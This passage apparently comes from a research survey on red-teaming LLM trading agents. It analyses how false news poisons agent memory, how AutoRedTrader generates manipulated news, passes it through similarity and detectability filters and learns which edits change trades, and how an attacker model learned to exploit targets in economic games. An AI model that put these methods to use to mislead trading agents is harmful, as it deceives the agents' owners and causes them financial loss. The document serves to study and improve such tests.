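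A false report can stay in a trading agent's memory for a long time. FinMem adds five points to the importance of an item that it identifies as pivotal to a successful investment. Items that meet a further condition move to a deeper layer, where the program treats them as new when it calculates recency. The rule is meant to keep useful information, but it rewards items associated with good trades, whether or not they are true. If a false report leads the agent to sell and the market then happens to fall, the rule can reward the report as useful information.

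Ordinary news can end up in the deep layer. In an example from Li and colleagues, a Tesla agent's deep layer in October 2022 held a news item about a large investor's bets against the company. The agent listed this item among the memories that contributed to a decision to buy. A false item that reached the deep layer could remain available for about six months.

In the same example, the deep layer contains one of the agent's reflections, in which it predicts further short-term growth, partly because recent news about Tesla was positive. If such news were false, the conclusion would remain in the reflection even after the program had deleted the news item. An owner who discovers a false item therefore also has to remove the reflections based on it. The ID numbers the agent records with each decision would help trace them.

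The evidence that this happens in practice is still indirect. Yan and colleagues misled both of their agents by adding fake trades directly to saved records, which shows that agents rely on such records. But the agent would first have to include a false news item in its own summary and then retrieve it in a search. AutoRedTrader sends its items through the search, but it adds new ones every day, so its results don't show how long a single item influences the agent.

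### Choices a tester has to make

To specify a POMDP, a tester must settle several questions that an informal description can leave open. AutoRedTrader answers some of them.

The tester has to specify what is hidden from the agent. Liu and colleagues state only that the agent has incomplete numerical and textual information about the market. InvestorBench divides the market into observable and unobservable parts, but places the agent's own reflections in the unobservable part, which confuses the market with the agent's view of it. For a red-teaming test, the hidden part of the state must also include whether each news item is genuine, which the tester knows but the agent doesn't.

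AutoRedTrader is clearer about what enters each observation, since its formulas specify which news the agent searches in each run. The text that the attack adds to the system prompt changes the policy, the rule by which the agent turns what it knows into an action, but not the observations.

The timing of news is less clear. Bitcoin trades around the clock, so the data provider chooses when a trading day ends. If news items carry only a date, the agent might read an evening report before trading at an earlier price. Testers call this look-ahead, which means using information that was not yet available at the time of the simulated decision. Liu and colleagues rule it out for the price history they give the agent as a defence, but they state no matching rule for news.

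The agent's memory also needs a starting state. InvestorBench begins with a warm-up period, in which the agent sees the next day's price move and stores explanations of it. For Bitcoin, this period ran from 11 February to 4 April 2023. AutoRedTrader's test runs from 1 March to 29 April 2023, so 35 of its 60 days fall within InvestorBench's warm-up dates. An agent that started the test with that warm-up memory would already have stored explanations of price moves it was supposed to predict. Liu and colleagues use different news data and may well have built the memory differently, but they don't describe a warm-up, so readers cannot rule out this problem.

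During the test, the attacked agent can either keep its memory from day to day or start each day with a copy of the clean agent's memory. Restoring the clean copy isolates the effect of one day's news. Keeping the memory shows how effects build up, but the 60 decisions are not independent trials, because a false item from the first week can influence a trade in the third. AutoRedTrader's formulas use the word "memory" for both runs without a date, so they don't specify which option it uses. Its stated aim of measuring gradual influence suggests that the attacked agent keeps its own memory.

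Finally, the tester chooses between one-off and daily injection. AutoRedTrader uses daily injection, which represents a sustained campaign. The 16 changed decisions in its test could be 16 separate effects or a few effects that each lasted several days. A one-off test, which is closer to the case of a single false post, would add a false item on one day, return to genuine news, and count the days until the two runs make the same decisions again.

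A one-off test could also show why an effect lasts. The tester would rerun the simulation twice from the day after the attack, once with the clean memory restored and the changed holdings kept, and once with the original holdings restored and the changed memory kept. If the decisions return to normal only when the clean memory is restored, the false item was still affecting the agent through its memory. The tester would need to repeat this from many starting days.

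### Whether AutoRedTrader uses the model

AutoRedTrader uses the POMDP as little more than a description. Liu and colleagues don't write out the states, transitions, observation probabilities or discount factor, and their agent doesn't compute a belief over states. Their results come from comparing decisions, retrieved items and returns between runs, and don't depend on the POMDP.

InvestorBench, by Li and colleagues, goes somewhat further by defining the states, actions, reward and discount factor, and setting the goal of maximising expected total profit. Its formula uses the agent's daily reflection as the belief, but this reflection is text rather than a probability distribution. The paper gives no transition or observation probabilities, and its experiments compare 13 language models without calculating what the best possible agent would do.

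That calculation would be useful in a red-teaming test because it would show how strongly an agent should react. In the two-signal example, an agent with good reason to believe that news is right 80% of the time is right to sell, even though the report is false. If the agent has learned that news is right only 55% of the time, selling is an overreaction. Counting changed decisions would not distinguish these two sales. To do that, the tester needs a market whose hidden direction and signal accuracy are known, and recorded prices provide neither.

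## Choosing where the simulated prices come from

A tester can take prices from four kinds of market. Historical replay plays back recorded prices. With altered history, the tester changes those records before the agent sees them. In a simulated exchange, programs trade with one another and their orders set the price. In live paper trading, the agent reads live market data and places simulated orders at current prices.

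| Source of prices | Can the agent's orders move the price? | Can the tester repeat the same day? | Could the model already know what happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | No | Yes | Yes, if its training data covers the period |
| Altered history | No | Yes | In part, because the original events remain recognisable |
| Simulated exchange | Yes | Yes, apart from randomness in the models' answers | No |
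| Live paper trading | No | No | No |

Most tests with false news use historical replay, including AutoRedTrader. It is cheap, and the clean and attacked runs see exactly the same prices.

### Rules for a fair replay

To rule out look-ahead, replay needs a strict data cut-off before each decision. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 20 large American stocks, keeps the time stamp of every data point, and gives the agent up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. The cut-off must also apply to any tools the agent can use. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) locks its company-filings tool to the simulated date. A replay is unfair if the agent has open web search, because the agent could look up later prices or find out that a reported event never happened.

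The same cut-off should apply to the attacker. A program that writes false news for 10 March shouldn't have information about how the price moved on 11 March, or it could time its stories better than any real attacker.

Orders should then fill at the next price available after the decision. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Chinese shares and fills each order at the next day's opening price. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports bad results that evening, and the stock opens at $92. An agent that reads the report and still sells at $100 avoids a loss that no real trader could have avoided. Its clean return is then too high, which makes any attack that hides the report look more damaging than it is. StockBench's rule is a little too lenient, since its agents see the opening price and then trade at it. In a real market, the price would have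 moved while the model was producing its decision.

Some orders shouldn't fill at all. Chinese exchanges cap how far most shares can move in a day, and a share that has hit its upper limit has few sellers. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't let agents buy a share at its upper limit or sell one at its lower limit. They also log every invalid order instead of silently correcting it, so readers can see how often the agent placed one.

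Trading costs matter because an attack can make an agent trade more often. Zhu and colleagues charge 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, with a minimum of 5 yuan per order. At those rates, an agent that bought and sold with its whole account every day would lose about 11% of its money to costs in 60 days. By contrast, TradeTrap's adaptive agent paid no penalty when rewritten instructions made it trade about eight times as often.

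Under the last rule, the agent's orders do not change the recorded prices. This is realistic for a $10,000 account that trades a large company's shares, but not for a large order in a thinly traded stock. A tester should therefore keep orders small compared with the day's trading volume.

Recorded prices don't react to false news, so after a false report of an arrest, the replayed price moves as if nobody had believed it. In a real market, other readers might sell for an hour, and the fall would seem to confirm the story. An agent that compares news with prices can therefore detect false reports more easily in a replay than in a real market.

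Even with all these rules, a single replay is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues ran each agent three times on the same data. The returns of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. A clean run and an attacked run could easily differ by that much even if the attack had no effect.

### When the model remembers the period

If the model's training data covers the test period, the model may have memorised how prices moved, and the agent can trade on that instead of the evidence in its prompt. A cut-off on the agent's inputs doesn't prevent this form of look-ahead, because the later information comes from the model itself.

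AutoRedTrader's Bitcoin test has this weakness because it ends in April 2023, and any model with later training data could have seen both the prices and the commentary explaining them. By 2026, that includes almost every model a tester would choose. The main text of the paper doesn't name the language model behind the agent, so the extent of the problem in this test is unclear.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much such knowledge affects trading. They replaced stock codes with invented ones and calendar dates with day numbers, but left figures such as returns and volatility unchanged. Their agents receive price data and no news, yet one model that saw the real codes described a share as a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have learned from the prices. Given the same numbers with the codes hidden, the model declined to trade in all 25 test cases.

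In a further test, the agent saw only a list of stock codes and its account, with no market data. It still placed orders when the codes were real, but kept all its money in cash when they were invented.

This knowledge didn't improve the agent's returns. With tools for researching stocks, it had a median loss of 2.11% when it could see real names and dates, and 1.83% when it couldn't. A tester therefore can't assume that a model with ordinary returns is free of memorisation.

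Hiding names works only if the model cannot infer them. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 samples of the masked data and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. Telling the model to ignore what it remembers is not a substitute for masking. OracleProto, a 2026 forecasting study that Zhu and colleagues cite, found that such instructions fail.

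Masking is much harder when the agent reads news. A tester would have to replace the names of companies, people and products in every item, and a distinctive event could still reveal the company. The guessing test would also be a useful check on the masked news.

StockBench avoids the problem by using data from after the training cut-off of the models it compares. Its test period covers 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Chen and colleagues plan to keep replacing it with newer data, and they need to, because models released since then may have trained on data from that period.

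Zhu and colleagues object that each new model shortens the usable period, and that models with different cut-offs may have no long period in common. For example, DeepFund, a 2025 benchmark that tests each model only on dates after its cut-off, covered just 24 days and five stocks (Qian, Peng and colleagues, *When Agents Trade*, 2025).

The effect of memorisation on a red-teaming score is less obvious. The clean and attacked runs use the same model, so part of the effect cancels out when the tester compares them. But a model that has memorised a price rise is more likely to discount a false report of bad news, and its training data may also show that the event never took place. The agent would then seem harder to fool than it would be in live trading. If so, AutoRedTrader's 26.67% understates the risk for that agent. A tester could check by injecting the same kinds of false news into market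 periods before and after the model's training cut-off and comparing the share of changed decisions.

### Altered history

A tester can also change the recorded prices. This shows how an agent behaves when its market data is unreliable, and the new price path differs from the one the model may remember. But the altered prices have to stay plausible, or the test measures only how the agent handles a market that could not exist.

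In TraderBench, Yuan and colleagues use this method for cryptocurrency trading. They give each agent the recorded prices and three altered versions. The first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2% and occasional bursts of triple the normal trading volume. The second also changes trends and adds false breakouts, in which the price appears to leave its usual range and then returns. The third adds false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as those based on moving averages.

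The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines total return (35%), return relative to volatility (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and maximum drawdown (15%). The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Recorded prices | Random noise | False patterns | Targeted false signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
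| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, eight of 13 models scored about 33 at every level, with less than one point of variation. Yuan and colleagues count seven of 12 in the body of the paper and in the abstract on the ICLR conference's website. The extra model is probably a second version of Qwen3-32B with extended thinking switched on, which has its own row in the full results. The variation is also slightly larger than stated in the paper's abstract. The eight models' scores differ by 0.8 to 1.8 points across the four levels.

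Yuan and colleagues conclude that these models looked robust because they hardly responded to anything, either barely trading or simply buying and holding. That is plausible, but they infer it from the scores and give no count of trades. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 were nearly as steady, with scores between 45.8 and 49.2, yet Yuan and colleagues describe them as active traders. A score could also stay steady if many trades changed but their gains and losses balanced. To tell whether an agent responded, a tester would have to compare its orders at each level.

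The results also did not get steadily worse as the manipulation became more deliberate. Random noise lowered Gemma3-27B's result by 28.5 points, while signals designed to deceive it lowered the result by only 7.5. GPT-4o did better with false signals than without them. Yuan and colleagues ran each model once, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

TraderBench alters prices but not news, so it provides little evidence about how agents respond to false headlines. Its practical lesson for a news test is to check first that the agent trades when the news hasn't been manipulated.

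Anyone who alters historical prices must also decide which prices determine the agent's profit. If orders fill at the altered prices, the agent is trading in a different market, and its signals are accurate for that market. If the agent sees altered prices but its orders fill at the original ones, its data feed is false. In the decision model from the previous section, the first option changes the state and the second changes only the observation. Yuan and colleagues don't specify which they used. The second option more closely resembles a data attack such as the fake price service in TradeTrap.

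### A simulated exchange

In a simulated exchange, orders determine prices, so false news can move the market. The tester also knows what each share is really worth.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market of this kind in which language models trade with one another. Each model's standing instructions assign it a role. Value investors buy shares that look cheap, momentum traders follow trends, and contrarians trade against the crowd. Market makers offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. Other roles include speculators, optimists and pessimists. For comparison, the software also includes traders that follow fixed rules.

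Language models answer too slowly for continuous trading, so the market runs in rounds. In each round, every agent receives recent prices and volumes, the order book, its own holdings, and information about dividends and interest. It returns an estimate of the share's value, a price forecast, its orders, and its reasons.

The program processes the orders in random sequence, so that no agent always goes first. It adds limit orders, which set the worst price the agent will accept, to the order book. It then matches market orders, which trade at the going price, first with one another and then with the book. Within the book, it fills the order with the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest. Any unmatched part of a market order stays in the book as a limit order. Before each trade, the program checks that the buyer has the cash and the seller has the shares.

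In the standard set-up, a share pays a dividend of either $0.40 or $2.40 per round with equal probability, an average of $1.40. Cash earns 5% interest per round. A share that pays $1.40 per round forever is therefore worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. The experimenter can show this value to the agents or hide it.

This market has no news feed, and the share's value never changes, so there is nothing for news to report. To test false news, a tester would have to add several things:

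- **Events that change the value.** For instance, the average dividend might fall permanently from $1.40 to $1.12, which lowers the share's value to $22.40.
- **Genuine news about those events.** The news needs a known error rate, so that agents have a reason to use it without trusting it completely.
- **A delivery rule.** The tester decides which agents receive which item and when. Lopez-Lira's software already lets the experimenter give each agent different information.
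- **False items with a hidden label.** The tester runs the same market with and without them.

With these additions, a tester could separate a reasonable reaction from an excessive one. Suppose a dividend cut has a 10% chance of happening and news about it is right 80% of the time. After a report of a cut, the probability of a real cut is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%, and the share is worth about $26.28 on average. An agent that weighs the report correctly would value the share at that amount, while one that believes the report outright would value it at $22.40. Both would want to sell if the price were still $28. The tester can see the difference even when the trades are the same, because Lopez-Lira's agents state a value every round.

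Other simulated markets already contain some of these parts. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) exposed its agents to an interest rate cut and an inflation shock, and *When AI Meets Finance (StockAgent)* (2024) added emergencies and an after-hours discussion board. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), TwinMarket has a news system and a social network through which rumours can spread. But an interest rate cut in a simulation is a true event, so a tester would still have to add false reports and a matching run without them.

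Lopez-Lira's own market has moved in this direction. The June 2025 version had one stock and did not allow short-selling. By November, it had several stocks, and agents could sell short, borrow and message each other. In one scenario, the price starts at the stock's true value of $28. Two "influencers" try to manipulate the price with messages, four "herd followers" are open to social influence, and two value investors and a contrarian also take part. The influencers first called the stock undervalued, and the price rose 10% to $30.80 by the third round. They then called it overvalued, and the herd followers changed their view too.

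The scenario shows that messages can move prices in this market, but the herd followers' role made them easy to sway, so we can't infer from it how an ordinary trading agent would react. To attribute the rise to the messages, a tester would also have to run the same market without the influencers.

The broader problem is that the results depend on how the designer sets up the traders. Lopez-Lira found that agents follow their instructions even when this loses them money, and that different mixes of agents produce bubbles or slow reactions to information. In another simulated market, Vidler found that all trading stopped if the language model was even slightly averse to trading.

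Real traders may also behave differently from language models. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran language models through a classic experiment in which people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and the models didn't reliably produce large bubbles. A price fall in a market made up only of language models is therefore a poor predictor of how the same story would affect prices on a real exchange.

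A tester can reduce this dependence by placing only a few language-model agents among a fixed background of rule-based traders. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a language model to decide whether an agent wants to buy or sell and conventional rules to set the order's price, because language models are unreliable with numbers.

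### Live paper trading

Live trading prevents agents from relying on memorised prices, because tomorrow's prices are not in any model's training data. Qian and colleagues built Agent Market Arena, a platform that has run live with simulated money since 1 August 2025. Its agents combine four agent designs with five language models, and they trade Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. Every agent starts with the same capital, reads the same daily summary of prices and news, and makes one decision at a fixed time each day.

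The news comes from news services, X and Reddit. A language model condenses it into the daily summary, and two reviewers checked a sample of 40 summaries. Most of the dating errors they found occurred because a service delivered content a day or two late. This also matters for replay, because the content of a news item may not be from the date it carries.

The platform's formula for returns leaves out trading costs. It also multiplies each day's decision by the price change from the previous day to that day. Taken literally, the formula rewards an agent for a price move that had already happened, although Qian and colleagues state elsewhere that they use the next day's return. Timing errors like this are easy to make, so a tester should check the code as well as the formula.

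On each of the four assets, the HedgeFundAgent design earned the same return, to two decimal places, with all five language models. This calls for caution in using the platform to test attacks, because if replacing the whole model doesn't change the outcome, a false headline may not either. The agent would then look robust for the same uninteresting reason as TraderBench's inactive models.

A tester could still run two copies of an agent side by side on the live feed and add false news to only one, provided the false items never reach the public. The comparison is valid for that day, but the tester cannot repeat it under identical conditions because the prices, the genuine news and the agents' holdings will have changed by the next day. If a false item fails, the program cannot revise it and try again on the same morning.

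Recording everything the agents read would make the test repeatable, but would also turn it into a historical replay. It would be a particularly good replay until new models train on data from that period.

Live tests are also slow. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which covers stocks and prediction markets, took 50 days. It found that agents that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in the other. An attack that works on a Bitcoin agent may likewise fail on one that trades shares, so a tester would need to run a weeks-long test in more than one market.

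### Matching the market to the question

A sensible rule is to use the simplest market in which the effect could occur. Historical replay is enough to test whether a false story changes an agent's trade, provided that the period is later than the model's training data. To test whether the agent notices that news and prices disagree, the tester also needs altered history, including cases where manipulated prices support the false story. Only a simulated exchange can show false news moving a price through the agents' own orders, and the size of that move applies only to the simulated market. Live paper trading is best kept for a final check of whether an attack found in replay still works on news and prices that the model has never seen.

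## Generating manipulated news and learning from the agent's reactions

A person can write false news for the simulated market in advance, or a program can generate it and adjust it to the agent's reactions. AutoRedTrader takes the second approach. It starts from real news, so each false item has a plausible subject, date and level of detail.

### AutoRedTrader's loop

AutoRedTrader repeats these steps:

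1. The program takes a genuine news item and picks a type of content change for it, sometimes together with one of five behavioural biases.
2. A language model alters the item.
3. Two filters check the altered version, which has to be similar to the original and hard to detect as misinformation. If it fails, the model rewrites it in a different style. If the rewritten version fails too, the program picks a new strategy and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
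4. The program adds the accepted version to the news store, where the original remains.
5. The agent searches the store, reads what it finds, and decides to buy, sell or hold.
6. The program compares this decision with the one from the clean run.
7. If the decisions differ, the program gives the strategies behind the false news more weight, which makes it more likely to pick them again.

Liu and colleagues publish the algorithm and the prompts, but not the filters' thresholds, the number of retries or the strength of the learning, so another team could build a similar system but couldn't repeat the test exactly.

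### What the program changes

The agent's system prompt gives it the five biases (overconfidence, loss aversion, anchoring, herding and confirmation bias). Herding leads it to follow the majority, and confirmation bias leads it to favour evidence that fits its first conclusion.

The published algorithm picks a bias for each news item, but the agent makes one decision from many items. Liu and colleagues don't explain which bias text the agent receives when the items' biases differ. The algorithm also passes the bias to the steps that alter and rewrite the news, but the published prompts for those steps have no placeholder for it, so the bias may not affect the news at all.

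The eight content changes create the false information:

| Type | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The reason given for an event | The event and its figures |
| Direction | Good news becomes bad, or bad news good | Names, dates and most figures |
| Tone | The wording becomes more optimistic or more cautious | All facts |
| Numbers | Figures such as revenue or growth | Whether they rose or fell |
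| Time period | Figures that belong to another period replace the real ones | The dates in the text |
| Financial concept | A related measure replaces the real one, such as net income for revenue | The figures |
| Entity | The news concerns a competitor, subsidiary or other related subject | The figures and dates |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above | Not specified |

The last type may correspond to an eighth prompt in the paper's appendix, which adds vague attributions and a more formal tone to make a text look more credible.

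Some changes only work on certain news items, since a text without figures has no numbers to alter. The appendix therefore includes a step that sorts items by which changes apply to them. Liu and colleagues don't explain how this step works with the weights, which are set as if all eight types of change were available. The types also seem designed for company news, with examples such as earnings per share and profit margins. Bitcoin, the only asset in the test, has no earnings, so some types may rarely have applied.

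The rewriting step has two styles, academic and journalistic, and is supposed to change the wording while preserving the altered meaning. The academic style calls for cautious phrasing, which may weaken the attack, because hedged reports were much less effective in Wang and Saxena's tests. The appendix appears to swap the headings of the two style prompts. If the code contains the same mistake, the program records each style's successes under the other style.

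### Subtle wording and large changes

The prompt that Liu and colleagues use for changing numbers explicitly requires strong changes, although they describe the edits as subtle and open their paper by asking whether small manipulations can redirect an agent. A reported 8% rise in a share price has to become a rise of 12–16% or of less than 4%, and a 30% fall has to become a fall of 45–60% or of less than 15%. Dollar amounts have to change by roughly half or more, profit margins by about 25–60%, and company forecasts by about 15–50%. Economic statistics such as inflation have tighter limits to keep them plausible.

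If a news item gave Bitcoin's price as $20,000, changing that figure by 50% would make it $10,000 or $30,000. The agent has the real price in its market data, so an edit this large also tests whether it notices an obvious conflict.

The direction change is larger still because it reverses every market implication in the text. For example, it turns a report of strong demand into one of weak demand, which an owner is unlikely to consider subtle.

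The manipulations are subtler in wording than in meaning. Changing a figure or reversing a verb leaves most of the sentence intact, so it still reads like ordinary news, but the meaning can change substantially. Changes of tone or financial concept can be subtle in both wording and meaning. Liu and colleagues don't report success rates by type of change, so it's unclear whether the subtle edits or the large ones changed the agent's trades. Their results show that plausible-looking false news can affect an agent, but not that a slight shift of emphasis is enough.

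Even small edits may affect an agent's decisions. Wang and Saxena cite a study of pricing agents in which an attacker changed the format of the numbers, the order of the competitors or the commentary. The agents set different prices even though all the values stayed the same.

### The similarity filter

The similarity filter scores how similar the altered item is to the original and should reject it if the score is too low. According to the paper, every item in the final set passes both this filter and the detectability filter, but the published algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

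The algorithm checks whether the first altered version is close enough to the original and hard to detect. If it fails either check, the model rewrites it, but the algorithm then repeats only the detection check. An item that failed because it was too different from the original can therefore enter the news store after a change of style, even though rewriting is more likely to move it further from the original than closer.

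This is easy to fix by having the program compare the rewritten text with the original as well. It should also check that the planned change is still there, since a rewrite can drop an altered figure or add an unintended claim. Liu and colleagues don't report how many items were rewritten this way, so the effect on their results is unknown.

A second problem is that the program could score contradictory texts as similar, even if it rechecked every item. Programs often compare texts using embeddings, the lists of numbers that the agent's memory search also uses. They calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that such scores mostly reflect the topic. In its example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" can look similar because both are about the colour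 of a horse.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about grant funding that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their embedding similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. This is a single example from one embedding model, but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. A cosine threshold can accept two texts that differ in a negation, in who did what to whom, or in which noun an adjective describes. Training an embedding model to notice such differences can make it worse at searching unfamiliar material.

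These findings apply to AutoRedTrader only if its similarity filter uses embeddings, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper calls the filter an "evaluation agent", so it could be a language model that gives a score and recognises reversals. An item with reversed meaning would then fail the filter, go to the rewriting step, and possibly enter the store without a second similarity check. Either way, passing the filter is weak evidence that an edit was small.

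Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on AutoRedTrader, used stricter checks when they built a benchmark of altered financial news for *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*. The benchmark uses four of the same types of change: direction, numbers, tone and cause. The program regenerated texts whose length differed too much from the original, and a separate model checked that changes of tone didn't reverse the sentiment. A financial analyst then reviewed every item, a second expert checked a sample, and two annotators assessed the items independently.

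After the analyst's review, the later checks still cut the set from 2,042 items to 1,826. Tone items had the heaviest losses. About one in five was dropped, often because reviewers couldn't agree whether the text was a valid exaggeration or had changed the meaning. Liu and colleagues describe no human review, so some of AutoRedTrader's items probably don't match their labels. Wrong labels also affect the learning step. If an item labeled as a change of tone actually reverses the news and the agent sells, the program learns that changes of tone work.

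### The detectability filter

The detectability filter estimates how easily a text can be recognised as misinformation and rejects texts that score too high. Liu and colleagues argue that the program needs the rewriting step because small edits often leave traces in the wording and fail this check.

Jiang and colleagues' results raise doubts about how well such a filter works. They gave 14 language models single paragraphs and asked whether each paragraph had been manipulated. The best model was right 53.6% of the time without worked examples, barely better than guessing, and the best result with eight examples was 56.7%. The models were right 85–97% of the time when they saw the original next to the altered version and had to name the type of change.

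If AutoRedTrader's filter is a general language model that is given only the altered text, it may reject items almost at random. Suppose it flags half of all texts regardless of content, and every item passes the similarity check. A try fails only if the first version and its rewrite are both flagged, which would happen a quarter of the time. After three tries, fewer than 2% of items would have no accepted version, so the filter would barely restrict the attack.

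The filter may work better than that if it was built to recognise machine-written text or known patterns in fake news. But repeated attempts to pass one detector produce texts tailored to that detector, and a different one might catch them. To claim that the news is hard to detect, a tester should use one detector during generation and another for the final check, and report how often the second one flags genuine news.

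When Liu and colleagues removed both filters, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60. This suggests the filters helped, though chance could explain the difference and the test doesn't show which filter mattered.

### How the program learns

AutoRedTrader keeps a count of past successes for each bias, each content change and each writing style. It turns the count into a weight:

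weight = 1 + α × past successes

The setting α controls how strongly a success affects later choices. The program chooses each strategy with a probability equal to the strategy's weight divided by the total weight of all strategies in the same group.

At the start, the eight types of content change each have a weight of 1 and a probability of 12.5%. Suppose α is 1 and one type collects three successes while the others have none. Its weight rises to 4 and the total to 11, so its probability becomes 4/11, or about 36%. The probability of each of the other seven falls to 1/11, or about 9%. No probability drops to zero, so the program can still try types that failed at first and discover whether they work later.

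How much the program learns from each success depends heavily on α. With α at 0.1, three successes raise the probability from 12.5% to only about 16%. With α at 10, a single success raises it to 61%. Liu and colleagues don't state which value they used.

The idea comes from the Pólya urn, a model in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) explains that medical researchers have used similar urns to assign patients to treatments. In one well-known version, the play-the-winner rule, a success adds a ball for the treatment that worked, and a failure adds one for the alternative.

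AutoRedTrader's rule doesn't count failures. If one type of change works three times in three attempts and another works three times in 30, both get the same weight. A simple fix is to record attempts too and estimate a success rate for each type. The formula (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2) gives 80% for the first type and 12.5% for the second. The program would still need to try every type occasionally, because three attempts are too few for a reliable estimate.

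### Early luck

A type that succeeds early gets more attempts, and so more chances to succeed again. Suppose that all eight content changes are equally effective, α is 1, and the program credits each of 16 changed decisions to one type. There is then about a 60% chance that some type ends up with at least six successes, three times the average of two. If the program were always equally likely to choose each type, the chance would be about 8%. A tester could easily conclude that the agent is especially vulnerable to a type that was only lucky.

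More data would help. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (Sariev, Fortini and Petrone, 2021) proves that, in a related class of urns, the draws eventually concentrate on the colours with the highest expected reinforcement. If several colours tie, their final proportions are random. But this result describes the long run, and AutoRedTrader's test lasted only 60 days. The agent's memory and holdings also changed during the test, so the most effective strategy may have changed too.

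AutoRedTrader can combine five biases, eight content changes and two styles in 80 ways. Sixteen changed decisions would give each combination an average of 0.2 successes, far too few to rank them. The program avoids this problem by keeping 15 separate counts, one for each bias, change and style. However, it can't learn that two strategies work only together. For instance, a change of numbers might work in a journalistic style but fail in an academic one, and the program would record only moderate success for each part.

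It's also unclear how often the program updates its counts. Liu and colleagues write that feedback arrives after each "simulation round", which could mean one day or a full 60-day run. If it means a day, the reported success rate combines early attacks, made before the program had learned anything, with later ones. If it means a full run, the program may have practised on the same days it was later tested on.

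A tester can resolve this by letting the program learn in one period, then freezing its weights and measuring the attack in another. To show that the learning helped, the tester would also run the same attack with equal weights in the second period. Liu and colleagues compared versions with and without feedback on the same 60 days, and the difference was only three changed decisions.

### Which false item deserves the credit

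The agent usually reads several false items before deciding. In the full attack, 69% of items are manipulated, so three or four of every five the agent retrieves would typically be false. When the trade changes, the program has to assign credit to particular strategies. The update uses both decisions and the list of retrieved items, according to the published formula, but the formula doesn't specify how the credit is divided.

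If every false item the agent retrieved counts as a success when its decision changes, ineffective items get credit for changes that effective ones caused. This also favours strategies that are already common, because items from a frequently used strategy will usually be among those retrieved when a decision changes, even if something else caused the change. The extra credit then leads the program to use that strategy even more.

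An older false item, rather than that day's news, may change a decision through the agent's memory or holdings. Some decisions may also change because the agent behaves randomly. In all these cases, the program would reward whichever false items the agent happened to retrieve that day.

Rerunning the decision can better show which false items changed a trade. The tester restores the agent's memory and holdings from before the changed decision, then removes all of that day's false items. If the agent still makes the changed trade, something else caused it. If it returns to the clean decision, the tester reruns it, removing one false item at a time, to see which items the change depends on. This misses cases where either of two items is enough to cause the change, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination of four items takes 16 decisions, which is practical for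 a simple agent but takes a lot of compute for one that makes many model calls per trade.

An option that uses fewer resources is to add only one false item per day, chosen at random from the eight types. This makes it much clearer which item caused a success, but the test no longer resembles a large campaign and takes longer to collect successes.

### An opponent that learns from profit alone

AutoRedTrader searches within a list of biases and edits that people drew up in advance. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the attacker and gives it no list of attacks. The model plays an economic game against the target and tries to earn as much as possible. Its only feedback is how much it earned, and no judge labels its messages as deceptive.

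The search adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an existing method for finding jailbreaks. It starts with a prompt that tells the attacker how to play. A model writes several variants of the prompt, and the attacker plays multiple games with each one. The program keeps the variants with the highest average profit and varies them again. The search used three variants per prompt, four surviving prompts per round, and five rounds, which makes up to 60 variants for each target and game. GPT-5.2 was the attacker throughout, and the six target models included GPT-5.2 itself.

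In each of the four games, two players could send each other messages over at most ten turns:

- In ultimatum bargaining, they divided 100 units, and each had a cost of 30. An agreement therefore created a joint surplus of 40, and without one both got nothing.
- In the first-price auction, they bid for an item worth 30 to each, and the winner paid its own bid.
- In bilateral trade, a buyer valued a service at 80, and providing it cost the seller 40.
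- In the provision-point game, they funded a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each.

The table shows the attacker's average surplus, with the lowest and highest figures across the six targets. Each figure comes from 20 games.

| Game | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.3–22.0 | 39.1–65.0 |
| First-price auction | 4.5–14.5 | 16.8–29.2 |
| Bilateral trade | 17.9–29.1 | 36.8–60.3 |
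| Provision-point game | 14.5–21.0 | 30.0–70.0 |

The attacker earned more against every target in every game. In all the games except the auction, a surplus above 40 means the target lost money when it could have broken even by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B did worst in ultimatum bargaining, where it accepted 5 of the 100 units in every game and lost 25 after its cost.

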